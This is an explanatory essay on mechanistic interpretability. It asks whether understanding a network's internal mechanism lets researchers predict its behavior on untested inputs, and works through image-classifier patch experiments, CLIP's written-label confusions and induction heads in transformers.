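# When a known neural network mechanism correctly predicted behavior on untested inputs

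## What it means to predict behavior from a mechanism

Training a neural network adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network gives good answers on example data. The finished weights come with no explanation of how they produce those answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find one by examining the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output. A *mechanism* is the internal computation by which a network turns some class of inputs into outputs, described as steps that a researcher can check against the weights and activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical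 goal. That standard is demanding, since explaining what a network has already done is much easier than predicting what it will do.

Knowing how a program works can let us predict behavior that tests miss. Suppose two programs decide whether a year is a leap year. Program A answers yes whenever the year is divisible by 4. Program B follows the full calendar rule, which excludes years divisible by 100 unless they are also divisible by 400. The programs agree on all 199 years from 1901 to 2099, because the only century year in that range is 2000, which is a leap year under both rules. They disagree on 2100, which only program A counts as a leap year. No test within the original range can reveal this difference, but anyone who reads the code can predict it without running either program. Millière and Buckner (2024) similarly argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that matching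 a language model's inputs and outputs gives only weak evidence about what happens in between.

Something similar happened with hardware in 1994, when Intel's Pentium chip was found to get certain divisions wrong. The engineer Tim Coe, quoted in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, said the fault affected about one in nine billion random pairs of numbers. Random testing was therefore nearly useless. MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited* describes how Coe, who had designed arithmetic units, took a list of reciprocals that the chip got wrong, guessed its division method, and built a model that reproduced every error on the list. The model also implied that numerators other than 1 could give larger relative errors, and he used it to find 4195835/3145727. He didn't own a Pentium, so, according to *A Tale of Two Numbers* (Moler, 1995), he drove to a computer store and borrowed a demonstration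 machine to try the division. The Pentium gave 1.33373906 instead of the correct 1.33382044.

Coe had a big advantage over people who study neural networks, because other engineers had designed the divider with a method that an engineer could recognize. Training doesn't follow engineering conventions, and researchers have to find a network's mechanism before they can predict anything from it.

### The parts of a transformer

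Current language models are transformers, and so are most of the small networks that researchers train to reverse-engineer. The description below follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens. These are words or pieces of words in a language model, but may be digits or game moves in a small experiment. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which becomes the starting value of the *residual stream* at that token's position.

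The residual stream is a vector at each token position that every component reads from and adds to. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because components only add to it, its value at any point is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components, so a researcher can work out how much each component contributed.

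An *attention head* moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. If x_j is the residual stream at position j, the head's output at position i is

$$h(x)_i = W_O W_V \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j$$

where the weights A_ij set how much the head takes from each position, and the matrices W_O and W_V set what it copies and in what form. Where a head takes information from and what it does with that information are thus separate questions, and a researcher can study them separately.

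An *MLP layer* (short for multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately, using a layer of neurons typically about four times as wide as the residual stream. Attention and MLP layers alternate, and GPT-3 has 96 of each.

A final matrix converts the residual stream into *logits*, one score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A *circuit* is the subset of these components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular mechanism.

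### How researchers look for a mechanism

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen quantity out of a network's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment you could recover the word from the ripples, but this wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

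*Ablation* means removing or neutralizing a component, usually by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over a dataset, to see what depends on it. Other components can partly make up for the loss, which can make an important component look minor. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a case where other components restored about 70% of the missing contribution.

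*Activation patching* is more selective. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with the saved value. If the logits shift from "Rome" toward "Paris", the activation carries information about which landmark the sentence is about. Different pairs of prompts test for different information. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead show where the model represents the language.

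Patching in only one direction can also miss parts of a circuit. Suppose a component works only when two others, A and B, both supply the right input. Restoring A alone in a run where both are wrong changes nothing, so A looks irrelevant, even though corrupting A in a correct run breaks the behavior. If the component needs only one of the two, restoring A fixes the behavior, but corrupting A in a correct run changes nothing.

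Even careful patching can show that a component affects behavior without showing what it computes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call the first causal relevance and the second causal role, and they illustrate the risk of confusing them with an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but after permanent damage to the region the song comes back. The sudden silencing had disturbed areas downstream, so the experiment overstated what the region itself did. Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching results apply only to the prompts used in the experiment. To predict behavior on a new input from a circuit, a researcher needs a description of what its parts compute that is general enough to apply to that input.

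### Four kinds of test

*Held-out inputs* are inputs from the same domain as the training data that researchers left out of training, such as the pairs of numbers withheld from a network that learned modular addition. Testing on them is a good way to expose memorization but a much worse way to distinguish between two general rules, because a rule that fits the training data usually fits similar inputs too. For example, holding out 1950 and 2036 would not have distinguished program A from program B.

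*Designed inputs* are ones that a researcher builds from knowledge of the mechanism, expecting a particular success or error. The year 2100 and Coe's division are both examples. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish these two kinds of test by whether researchers might have made the new observation anyway or would never have looked for it without the explanation they want to refute.

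*Out-of-distribution inputs* come from a different distribution than the training or analysis data, such as random tokens for a model trained on prose, or numbers longer than any in its training data. (Designed inputs are often out of distribution too.) Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give a toy case in which only such inputs help. A model translates English into Spanish, and in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron determines whether the translation uses the masculine "el". The training data can't show whether this neuron detects doctors or men, but a sentence about a woman who is a doctor can. The model is biased only if the neuron detects doctors. Not every change of distribution is a useful test, however. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper, calls for controlled shifts that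 leave the supposed mechanism intact and break the competing shortcuts.

A researcher can overwrite an activation, as in patching, and predict what the network will then do. This is a prediction about the effect of an intervention. Predicting the response to an input requires knowing both which internal states the input will produce and how the rest of the network will process them. Overwriting a state tests only the second part, because the researcher has set the state by hand.

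An intervention may also put the network in a state that no input would ever produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen in a simple case. Suppose the natural states for some class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a state r√2 from the center, which is outside the disc. Versions of the same argument work for nearly every shape except a box aligned with the axes. In real models, three common intervention methods also produced states that diverged from the natural ones.

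This drift is often harmless because it lies in directions that later layers ignore. But Grant and colleagues also construct networks where an unnatural state activates a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. That pathway yields exactly the output the researcher hoped for, so the hypothesis looks confirmed even though the network doesn't normally work this way.

### Three questions to ask of any prediction

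- Did the researchers fix the prediction before they ran the test?
- Does a rival account, one that fits the earlier data equally well, predict something else?
- How accurate was the prediction?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it matters if a hypothesis came before or after its data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who held that a theory can't predict a surprising result by luck, and John Stuart Mill, who thought that such successes impress only the ignorant. A thought experiment by Patrick Maher illustrates Whewell's side. One person watches 99 coin flips, then lists the results and predicts that the 100th will be heads. Another predicts the same 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would rather bet with the second person, though both predict heads on the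 100th flip. John Maynard Keynes argued that the date on which someone proposes a hypothesis adds no support by itself. In his view, a hypothesis that comes before its data usually had some independent reason behind it, and the extra support comes from that reason.

Keynes seems right that evidence supports a theory equally well whether it was found before or after the theory was proposed. The order is still worth checking because a researcher who explains a circuit chooses the components, prompts, metric and wording, and can fit these choices to known results. Fixing the prediction in advance prevents this. Some philosophers accept a weaker condition, under which known evidence counts as new if nobody used it to build the theory. Einstein's account of Mercury's orbit is the standard example. Under this condition, a mechanism read purely from the weights gains support from reproducing errors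 recorded earlier, although outsiders will find it hard to check whether the researchers had those errors in mind when they read the weights.

The most common weakness in such a result is that rival explanations predict the same behavior. If a network is right 99% of the time, almost any theory of how it works would predict that it will be right again. Karl Popper wanted predictions to be risky, meaning that we would have expected something else without the theory. Predicting a specific wrong answer from an otherwise accurate network meets that standard. Researchers in this field have already proposed rival explanations of the same model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi open with Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024, who analyzed the same algorithmic task and reached explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other.

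Some predictions give only a direction (more errors on these inputs than on those), while others give an error rate or the exact output. Correctly predicting the exact output is much stronger evidence when there are thousands of possible tokens than when there are two. A result is also more convincing if the researchers report every input they tried instead of a few good examples.

Coe's division does well on all three counts. He named the numbers before he had access to the chip. The rival description, the only one Coe had heard from Intel, was a random-looking fault with odds of one in nine billion, so this division should have come out right. The Pentium's answer went wrong at the fifth significant digit, a large error for a chip of that kind.

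### Why a correct prediction counts as evidence of understanding

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out to list the properties that make an explanation in interpretability more likely to be true. Two of these "explanatory virtues" bear directly on prediction. *Accuracy* is the probability that an explanation E assigns to the data researchers had when they proposed it, P(x_T | E). *Fruitfulness* is the probability it assigns to data they could not yet see, P(x_I | E). These are like a model's scores on its training set and test set. Fruitfulness is the better test of an explanation, as the test score is of a model, because an explanation with enough exceptions can fit any data already observed.

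Suppose someone believes that an unknown program follows rule A, then sees it answer no for 2100. They could change the rule to "4 divides the year, except in 2100", which fits every observation so far but wrongly predicts yes for 2200. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be *hard to vary*, meaning that no small edit improves the balance between fit and complexity, log P(x_T | E) − k(E), where k(E) is the complexity of explanation E. The patch adds a clause that explains only the answer for 2100, and testing on new inputs can expose such clauses.

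They also value *precision*, the degree to which an explanation predicts a few outcomes and rules out the rest. This expresses Popper's idea of a risky prediction in terms of probability. The claim that a network "may struggle with long sums" is hard to refute, so it gains little support when the network does struggle.

These standards describe what the field should do more than what it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score common methods against their list and rate circuit analysis poorly on fruitfulness. Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. Lee and colleagues would go further and judge interpretations by whether they predict behavior.

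Someone can predict a network's outputs, perhaps very accurately, without understanding the network, by training a second one to imitate it. In their companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare predictions without explanations to an oracle's, which can be believed only for reasons outside their content, such as a good track record. A track record on ordinary inputs is poor evidence about strange ones. With a known mechanism, the reason to believe a prediction is that the same steps will run on the new input and a person can work out the result.

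That reason holds only if the same steps run on the new input. In program A we know they do, because the same line of code handles both 1904 and 2100, but we can't assume this of a trained network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says the main risks of circuit research include that several circuits may implement the same behavior and that an explanation may cover only a narrow dataset. If a different circuit takes over when the input changes, a correct account of the old one will lead us to predict the wrong behavior with confidence.

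## Image classifiers, 2019 to 2021: designing pictures from known neurons

Some of the earliest attempts to predict a network's behavior from its internal workings used image classifiers. Most of these are convolutional networks, which apply the same neurons to every patch of an image, layer after layer, and output one logit per label. Neurons in early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and those in later layers to parts such as eyes and wheels. Many were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as "grey whale" and "frying pan".

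Researchers can quickly find out what a neuron responds to by looking through the dataset for the images that activate it most, or by using *feature visualization*, which adjusts an artificial image step by step until the neuron fires strongly. The result is a description such as "fires for dog heads". This is only part of a mechanism, because it leaves out how earlier layers produce the activation and what later layers do with it. Researchers can still use it to guess what to paste into a photograph to change the label.

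### A baseball that turns a whale into a shark

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped the inside of InceptionV1, the network that won the 2014 ImageNet classification challenge. They ran a million training images through it, recorded the activations at one random position in each, and arranged these vectors on a plane with similar ones close together. They then divided the plane into cells and made a feature visualization of each cell's average. To estimate how much an activation vector h contributed to class c, they computed

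$$h \cdot \nabla_h\, \text{logit}_c$$

which multiplies each activation by the rate at which the logit rises with it.

Comparing two similar classes on this map shows which features separate them. One feature that favored "great white shark" over "grey whale" seemed to respond to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth as well as to the red stitching on a baseball. In the last layer, it also contributed to the scores for various kinds of ball, baseball most of all. So the researchers pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the top label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Someone who didn't know about the network's features might have predicted "baseball" or no change, but probably not "great white shark".

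The other examples worked the same way. A round, shiny, metallic feature favored "scuba diver" over "snorkel" and also counted strongly toward "steam locomotive", apparently because the network used its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. Noodles favored "wok" over "frying pan", but pasting them in had less effect. Carter and colleagues point out that the noodle feature favored woks only slightly, which is consistent with the weaker effect, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

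They then tried ten patches on 1,000 training images from the relevant class. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about two in five images, or about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They compared each patch with one of random noise to check that it wasn't just covering up evidence for the original class.

The idea for each patch came before the test, since the map revealed these patches "before we knew to look for them", but the success rate was known only afterwards. Carter and colleagues also warn that some class comparisons reveal no such patch and that some features on the map have no effect when pasted in. The success rate of two in five therefore covers only the patches they chose to test, and is probably higher than the rate for everything the map might suggest.

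Whales and sharks are also easy to confuse, and *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) notes that these copy-paste attacks are much easier between related classes. Finding such attacks doesn't require understanding the network. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) reproduced earlier examples and found hundreds more with a fully automatic search. A working patch is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless someone had a reason to expect that particular patch to work.

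### Logical descriptions of neurons

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, made the descriptions more explicit. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognize scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. People had already marked which pixels of a separate set of images showed water, beds, the color blue and so on. A search program combined these concepts with AND, OR and NOT, looking for the formula L that best matched where neuron n fired:

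$$\text{IoU}(n, L) = \frac{|M_n \cap L|}{|M_n \cup L|}$$

Here M_n is the set of pixels where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5%, and L is the set of pixels that satisfy the formula. A perfect match scores 1. For example, one neuron's formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

Most matches were poor, with an average score of 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. The low scores may be partly due to the search, which isn't guaranteed to find the best formula (*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, 2025), but they are surely also due to the neurons themselves. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged 31% to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they fired for unrelated things.

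Because these neurons sit just before the output, the weight connecting a neuron to a class shows whether the neuron raises or lowers that class's score. A neuron that contributed to "clean room" also fired for ice and igloos, so Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, and the label changed to "clean room". Another neuron contributed to "swimming hole" and fired for water that wasn't blue. Making the water blue should therefore lower the score for "swimming hole", and when they did this, the label changed to "grotto". The formula predicted the shift away from "swimming hole" but not that the new label would be "grotto".

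The blue-water example also worked on several other networks trained on the same scenes, but the igloo example did not. The water example is therefore weaker evidence about this particular neuron. If many networks make the same error, the cause is probably a bias in their shared training data, and someone could have predicted the error by studying the photographs. The igloo error depended on something peculiar to ResNet-18, which a description of one of its neurons should capture.

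Mu and Andreas give no overall success rate. When they varied the size and position of the pasted objects, the igloo worked quite reliably, but a cradle meant to make the classifier label a street "fire escape" was less reliable. Laundry machines pasted onto a forest path sometimes produced "aqueduct" instead of the intended "viaduct".

They tried the same approach on a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One neuron fired for the word "nobody" and pushed the network toward answering "contradiction". As predicted, changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" made the network wrongly give that answer. But "nobody" was already known to be one of the words most strongly associated with contradictions in the training data, so counting words would have led to the same prediction.

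### Curve detectors and their handmade replacement

A formula like "water AND NOT blue" describes when a neuron fires but not how the network makes it fire. Researchers at OpenAI worked out how this happens for ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, each of which responds to curves at a particular orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the main step. Each of these neurons has positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The weights are arranged in the shape of the curve the neuron detects, so small pieces of curve excite it when they run in the right direction for their position. Pieces with the opposite orientation inhibit it.

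This account implies that a bare drawing of a curve should activate the neuron. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested this in *Curve Detectors* (2020) by drawing curves with different orientations and curvatures. The best drawings raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Changing the color or filling in the shape made little difference, as the researchers expected from looking at photographs.

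The researchers also considered whether the neurons might respond to any shape with the right orientation. They tested this with angles, because each arm can line up with part of the curve. The neurons responded to angles, but more weakly, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. Straight edges also produced a partial response. The evidence from photographs was less clear. One researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and the team estimated that curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of one neuron's expected activation. They attributed the rest to labeling errors and noise.

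In the strongest test, described in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the mechanism in an artificial network, setting its weights by hand using only their understanding of the algorithm. The new network's curve neurons responded much like InceptionV1's across a range of radii and orientations, but lacked their tolerance for different colors and textures. The network gives a specific activation for any curve, which is a much more precise prediction than whether an activation will rise or fall. However, the researchers had studied the original neurons' responses at length before building it, so the match isn't a clean prediction made in advance.

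The match is also between neurons rather than labels, so even a perfect model of ten neurons in an early layer wouldn't let us predict whether the network will label a photograph a clock or a wheel.

### Written labels that mislead a classifier

CLIP is an OpenAI model trained to match images from the internet with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) found that many neurons on its vision side respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responds to images of Spider-Man in costume, spiders and the word "spider". Another, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$".

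If the same neuron responds to an object and to its written name, writing the name on something else should push the classifier toward the wrong object. The researchers first tried this by putting false labels on household items, which often changed the classification. They then automated the test, writing a word or string at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation images. A probe trained on CLIP's activations assigned the labels, and an attack succeeded if the target class came out on top when it hadn't before. Goh and colleagues report these results:

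| Text added | Target class | How they found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | inspecting neurons | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | searching class names | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | inspecting neurons | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | inspecting neurons | 36.4% |

The text covered between 7% and 9% of the pixels. Without it, the classifier got 74.2% of the images right.

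The prediction came before the test, but only partly from neurons. According to the paper's list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that the model was learning to read, and proposed the attacks once it was clear that CLIP used text to classify images. Anyone who knew this could have guessed that "shark" would produce "great white shark". The finance neuron is more informative because "$$$" isn't the name of any class, but someone who knew only that CLIP learned from internet captions might still have guessed that dollar signs would suggest money.

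A changed label also doesn't show that CLIP failed to detect the object underneath, because the probe gives only one answer and an image of a dog covered in dollar signs contains evidence for two. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) supports the idea that CLIP processes written text through a separate pathway. It identifies attention heads that carry information about the text, and suppressing them improved accuracy under attack by up to 19.6% on one benchmark.

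### What texture matching would have predicted

According to Olah and colleagues, many people believed when this work appeared that image classifiers recognize little except textures such as fur, stitching, and ripples on water. They note that a texture detector that correlates with an object is hard to tell apart from a detector for the object itself.

Texture matching explains the pasted-patch results fairly well. Red stitching on white leather looks a bit like gums and teeth, and an igloo is white and smooth, like most clean rooms. Carter and colleagues attribute their results to detectors that respond to different things that look similar. They could tell from their map which resemblance would affect the network's output, but the baseball patch's success doesn't show that the network represents anything more abstract than a pattern of red and white.

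The curve drawings are much harder to explain by texture matching. A thin line on a plain background has almost no texture, so a texture detector should have responded weakly, and changing the color or filling should have mattered a lot. Neither happened, which counts against texture matching as an account of those ten neurons, though not of the whole classifier.

Texture alone also doesn't explain how CLIP responds to written labels. Adding "trash" to an image changed CLIP's label to a waste container, and adding "meow" changed it to a Siamese cat, although the two words have similar textures. If CLIP responded only to the texture of lettering, any added text should push images toward classes that usually contain text. InceptionV1 has text detectors that work roughly this way, and they contribute to "menu", "web site" and "book jacket".

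### Why the predictions gave only a direction

None of these researchers forecast that one word would work on 95% of images and another on 46%. The arithmetic of the last layer shows why this is hard. Suppose a network's logits are weighted sums of its final activations. Let z_o be the logit of the original label o and z_t that of the target t, and let a patch change each activation a_k by Δa_k. The target overtakes the original label only if

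$$\sum_k (w_{t,k} - w_{o,k})\,\Delta a_k > z_o - z_t$$

where w_{t,k} and w_{o,k} are the weights from activation k to the two labels. Knowing that one neuron responds to igloos and favors "clean room" over "corridor" gives the sign of one term on the left. It doesn't give that term's size, and the igloo will change many other activations as well. The right side is different for every photograph. So the description supports the claim that igloos make "clean room" more likely, but it can't identify the corridors whose labels will change. Running the network would settle the matter, but then there would be nothing left to predict.

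Better descriptions of single neurons would help only up to a point, because networks also spread features across several neurons. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1. These re-express a layer's activations as combinations of a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some neurons that had looked uninterpretable turned out to help represent interpretable features. OpenAI's researchers ran into a similar problem with CLIP, which could often recognize photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighborhood. They found no San Francisco neuron and no simple combination of neurons for "California" and "city" that would explain this ability.

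## Induction heads, 2021 to 2022: copying sequences of random tokens

Elhage and colleagues found a mechanism in small language models that predicts a single next token out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. If token B came right after token A earlier in the text, and A now appears again, the mechanism predicts B. This is a much more specific prediction than a description of an image classifier's neurons gives.

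Two attention heads in different layers carry it out. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic called the second one an *induction head*, by analogy with inductive reasoning. They traced the mechanism in a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers, which is simple enough to analyze by multiplying its weight matrices.

### How the two heads work

The weights A_ij of an attention head come from comparing vectors. At the current position i, the head computes a query, W_Q x_i. At each position j up to i, it computes a key, W_K x_j. The score for taking information from j is their dot product:

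$$s_{ij} = x_i^{T}\, W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j$$

Softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1. A head *attends* to a position when it gives that position a large weight.

To continue a repeated sequence such as A B ... A, an attention head at the second A has to attend to the earlier B. But the vector for B starts out the same whatever token came before it. In a one-layer model, the attention score depends only on the tokens at the two positions being compared, so no choice of W_Q and W_K can make the head select B because it followed A.

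A *previous-token head* in the first layer supplies the missing information by attending from each position to the one before it and copying that token's identity into the residual stream. Each position then holds both its own token and the preceding one. The induction head, in the second layer, builds its query from the current token and its keys from the preceding tokens, so it attends strongly to positions where the preceding token matches the current one. It then copies the token at that position by raising its logit. If nothing matches, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

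The whole account comes down to two matrices. Let W_E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and W_U the one that turns the residual stream into logits, and let the superscript p mark the weights of the previous-token head. Then

$$M_{QK} = W_E^{T}\, W_Q^{T} W_K\, W_O^{p} W_V^{p}\, W_E \qquad\qquad M_{OV} = W_U\, W_O W_V\, W_E$$

Each matrix has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry of the query-key matrix M_QK is the attention score between a current token and a position preceded by a given token. An entry of the output-value matrix M_OV is how much attending to one token changes the logit of another. If the account is right, both matrices should have large positive entries on the diagonal, because the current token should match positions preceded by the same token, and attending to a token should raise that token's logit.

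With about 2.5 billion entries in each matrix, nobody can check this by reading them, so Elhage and colleagues looked at eigenvalues. An eigenvector v of a matrix M is a vector that M only stretches or flips, so that Mv = λv, and λ is its eigenvalue. For M_OV, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination, which is roughly what copying is. A convenient summary is

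$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

The numerator of the ratio equals the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The ratio is close to 0 for a random matrix because its positive and negative eigenvalues tend to cancel. It is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive. In the two-layer model, every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues in both matrices.

This is strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits. Elhage and colleagues also considered whether the check was circular, since they had first noticed these heads for reading an unusual amount of information from the first layer and were now examining that same connection. The check could still have failed, because a strong connection can have negative eigenvalues.

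They later found a bug in the code that measured these connections. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the two-step description is somewhat too simple even for this small model.

### A repeated random sequence, token by token

Suppose the text consists of four random tokens, "lamp", "seven", "of" and "tax", followed by the same four again.

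| Position | Current token | Stored predecessor | Induction head attends to | Predicted next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | (start) | start | none |
| 2 | seven | lamp | start | none |
| 3 | of | seven | start | none |
| 4 | tax | of | start | none |
| 5 | lamp | tax | position 2, whose predecessor is "lamp" | seven |
| 6 | seven | lamp | position 3, whose predecessor is "seven" | of |
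| 7 | of | seven | position 4, whose predecessor is "of" | tax |
| 8 | tax | of | position 5, whose predecessor is "tax" | lamp |

At position 4 the mechanism has nothing to copy, because "tax" hasn't appeared before. A model that relies on it should therefore fail to predict the first token of the second copy, but predict every later token of that copy correctly. At position 8 the model should predict the start of a third copy, whether or not one follows.

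The rule is ambiguous when a token appears twice in the first copy with different successors, because a head that compares only one preceding token matches both successors equally well. Some induction heads avoid this problem by matching several preceding tokens.

### Testing the rule on random tokens

This rule does not depend on what the tokens mean or how often one follows another in ordinary text. A model trained on ordinary text should therefore be able to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, even though its training data contained almost no such sequences.

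Elhage and colleagues based their hypothesis on where the heads attended in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where names such as "Dursley" recur. They thought a single passage, and a famous one, was weak evidence of how the heads behave in general. They considered random tokens the hardest test available, because the usual statistics of language don't help predict them. They drew tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, repeated the sequence three times, and found that the heads attended to the token after an earlier copy of the current token, as predicted.

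The main rival account was a cruder kind of copying, which the same researchers had found in one-layer models. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied. These heads attend to earlier tokens that tend to follow the current one in the training data. That works reasonably well on prose, but when the tokens are random, those tendencies don't help predict the next one, so such a head could attend to the right token only by chance.

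The weights of the one-layer models also implied odd errors. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also favor "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because separate weights determine where it attends and how it affects the output. Elhage and colleagues often found such "bugs" in the weights, although they chose their examples partly because they were interesting and didn't measure how much the bugs worsened the models' predictions.

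The published evidence on random tokens is a diagram of where the heads attended in one sequence. It confirms the matching step, the first half of the mechanism, more directly than it confirms the prediction about the model's output.

### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

The follow-up, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), covered 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Most had MLP layers, which make the matrix analysis much harder, so the researchers instead defined induction heads by two behaviors a head must show on random tokens.

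To measure *prefix matching*, the researchers generated 25 random tokens, repeated them four times, and calculated the average share of a head's attention that went to the token an induction head should attend to. To measure *copying*, they used another random sequence and compared how much the head directly raised the logit of the token it attended to with how much it raised the logits of all the tokens in the sample. They rescaled this ratio to run from −1 to 1. One head in the largest model scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying.

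In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attended to the right token but lowered its logit instead of raising it.

Induction heads formed in every model with at least two layers and in no ordinary one-layer model. They appeared abruptly, between 1 and 5 billion tokens into training, at the same time as a visible bump in the training loss. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct next token, so lower is better.

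Olsson and colleagues looked at individual tokens in the *Harry Potter* paragraph to see what had changed. The models became much better at predicting tokens that completed a repeated sequence, such as the "leys" in a later "The Dursleys". They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, so they predicted it again. The induction rule implies this mistake, whereas a model that had memorized the book would have become better at "Mrs Potter". However, the researchers noticed the error afterwards and offered the passage as an illustration rather than as systematic evidence.

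A better test came from changing the architecture. If one-layer models fail only because a key can't include the preceding token, then supplying that token should fix them. Olsson and colleagues gave each head h a trainable number α^h and mixed every key with the one before it:

$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\, k_j^h + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha^h)\right) k_{j-1}^h$$

Here σ maps α^h into the range from 0 to 1. With this change, the one-layer model went through the same abrupt improvement as deeper models, and a two-layer model improved earlier than usual. This prediction is about training rather than an input, but it's hard to see why anyone would have expected the result without knowing the mechanism.

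Other researchers found similar results. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealized versions and measuring how much of the heads' contribution to the loss remained. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, the simple rule recovered about 65%. Letting the rule match two preceding tokens as well raised this to about 75%, leaving roughly a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, used the behavioral definition to find likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Researchers later found induction heads in a larger GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences with the right name.

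### Which part was an independent prediction?

Olsson and colleagues used repeated random tokens to decide which heads were induction heads. Those heads therefore copy repeated random tokens by definition, so their copying can't count as a successful prediction.

The earlier test doesn't have this problem. Elhage and colleagues picked out their heads from the connections between layers and from attention on prose, and only then tried random tokens, so the heads could have failed. (Both steps appear in the same paper, so readers have to take the order on trust.)

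In the small attention-only models, the prefix-matching and copying scores correlated well with eigenvalue-based measures, which researchers can compute from the weights without running the model. Someone could therefore have read the weights of these models and picked out the heads that would copy random tokens. Olsson and colleagues couldn't do this for models with MLP layers, where the evidence is mostly behavioral.

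More than one mechanism could produce this behavior. Olsson and colleagues report signs that some heads in GPT-2 work differently. In this version, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its *position*, and the induction head then attends one place further along. Both versions predict the same next token in every row of the table above. Testing a model on repeated random tokens can therefore show that it implements the rule, but not which of the two circuits it uses.

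I think the failure of one-layer models and their success with mixed keys are better evidence for the mechanism than the copying itself. Someone who had only noticed that language models tend to repeat earlier text might have guessed that they would repeat random tokens too, but would have had no reason to expect the other two results.

### A second route for copying text

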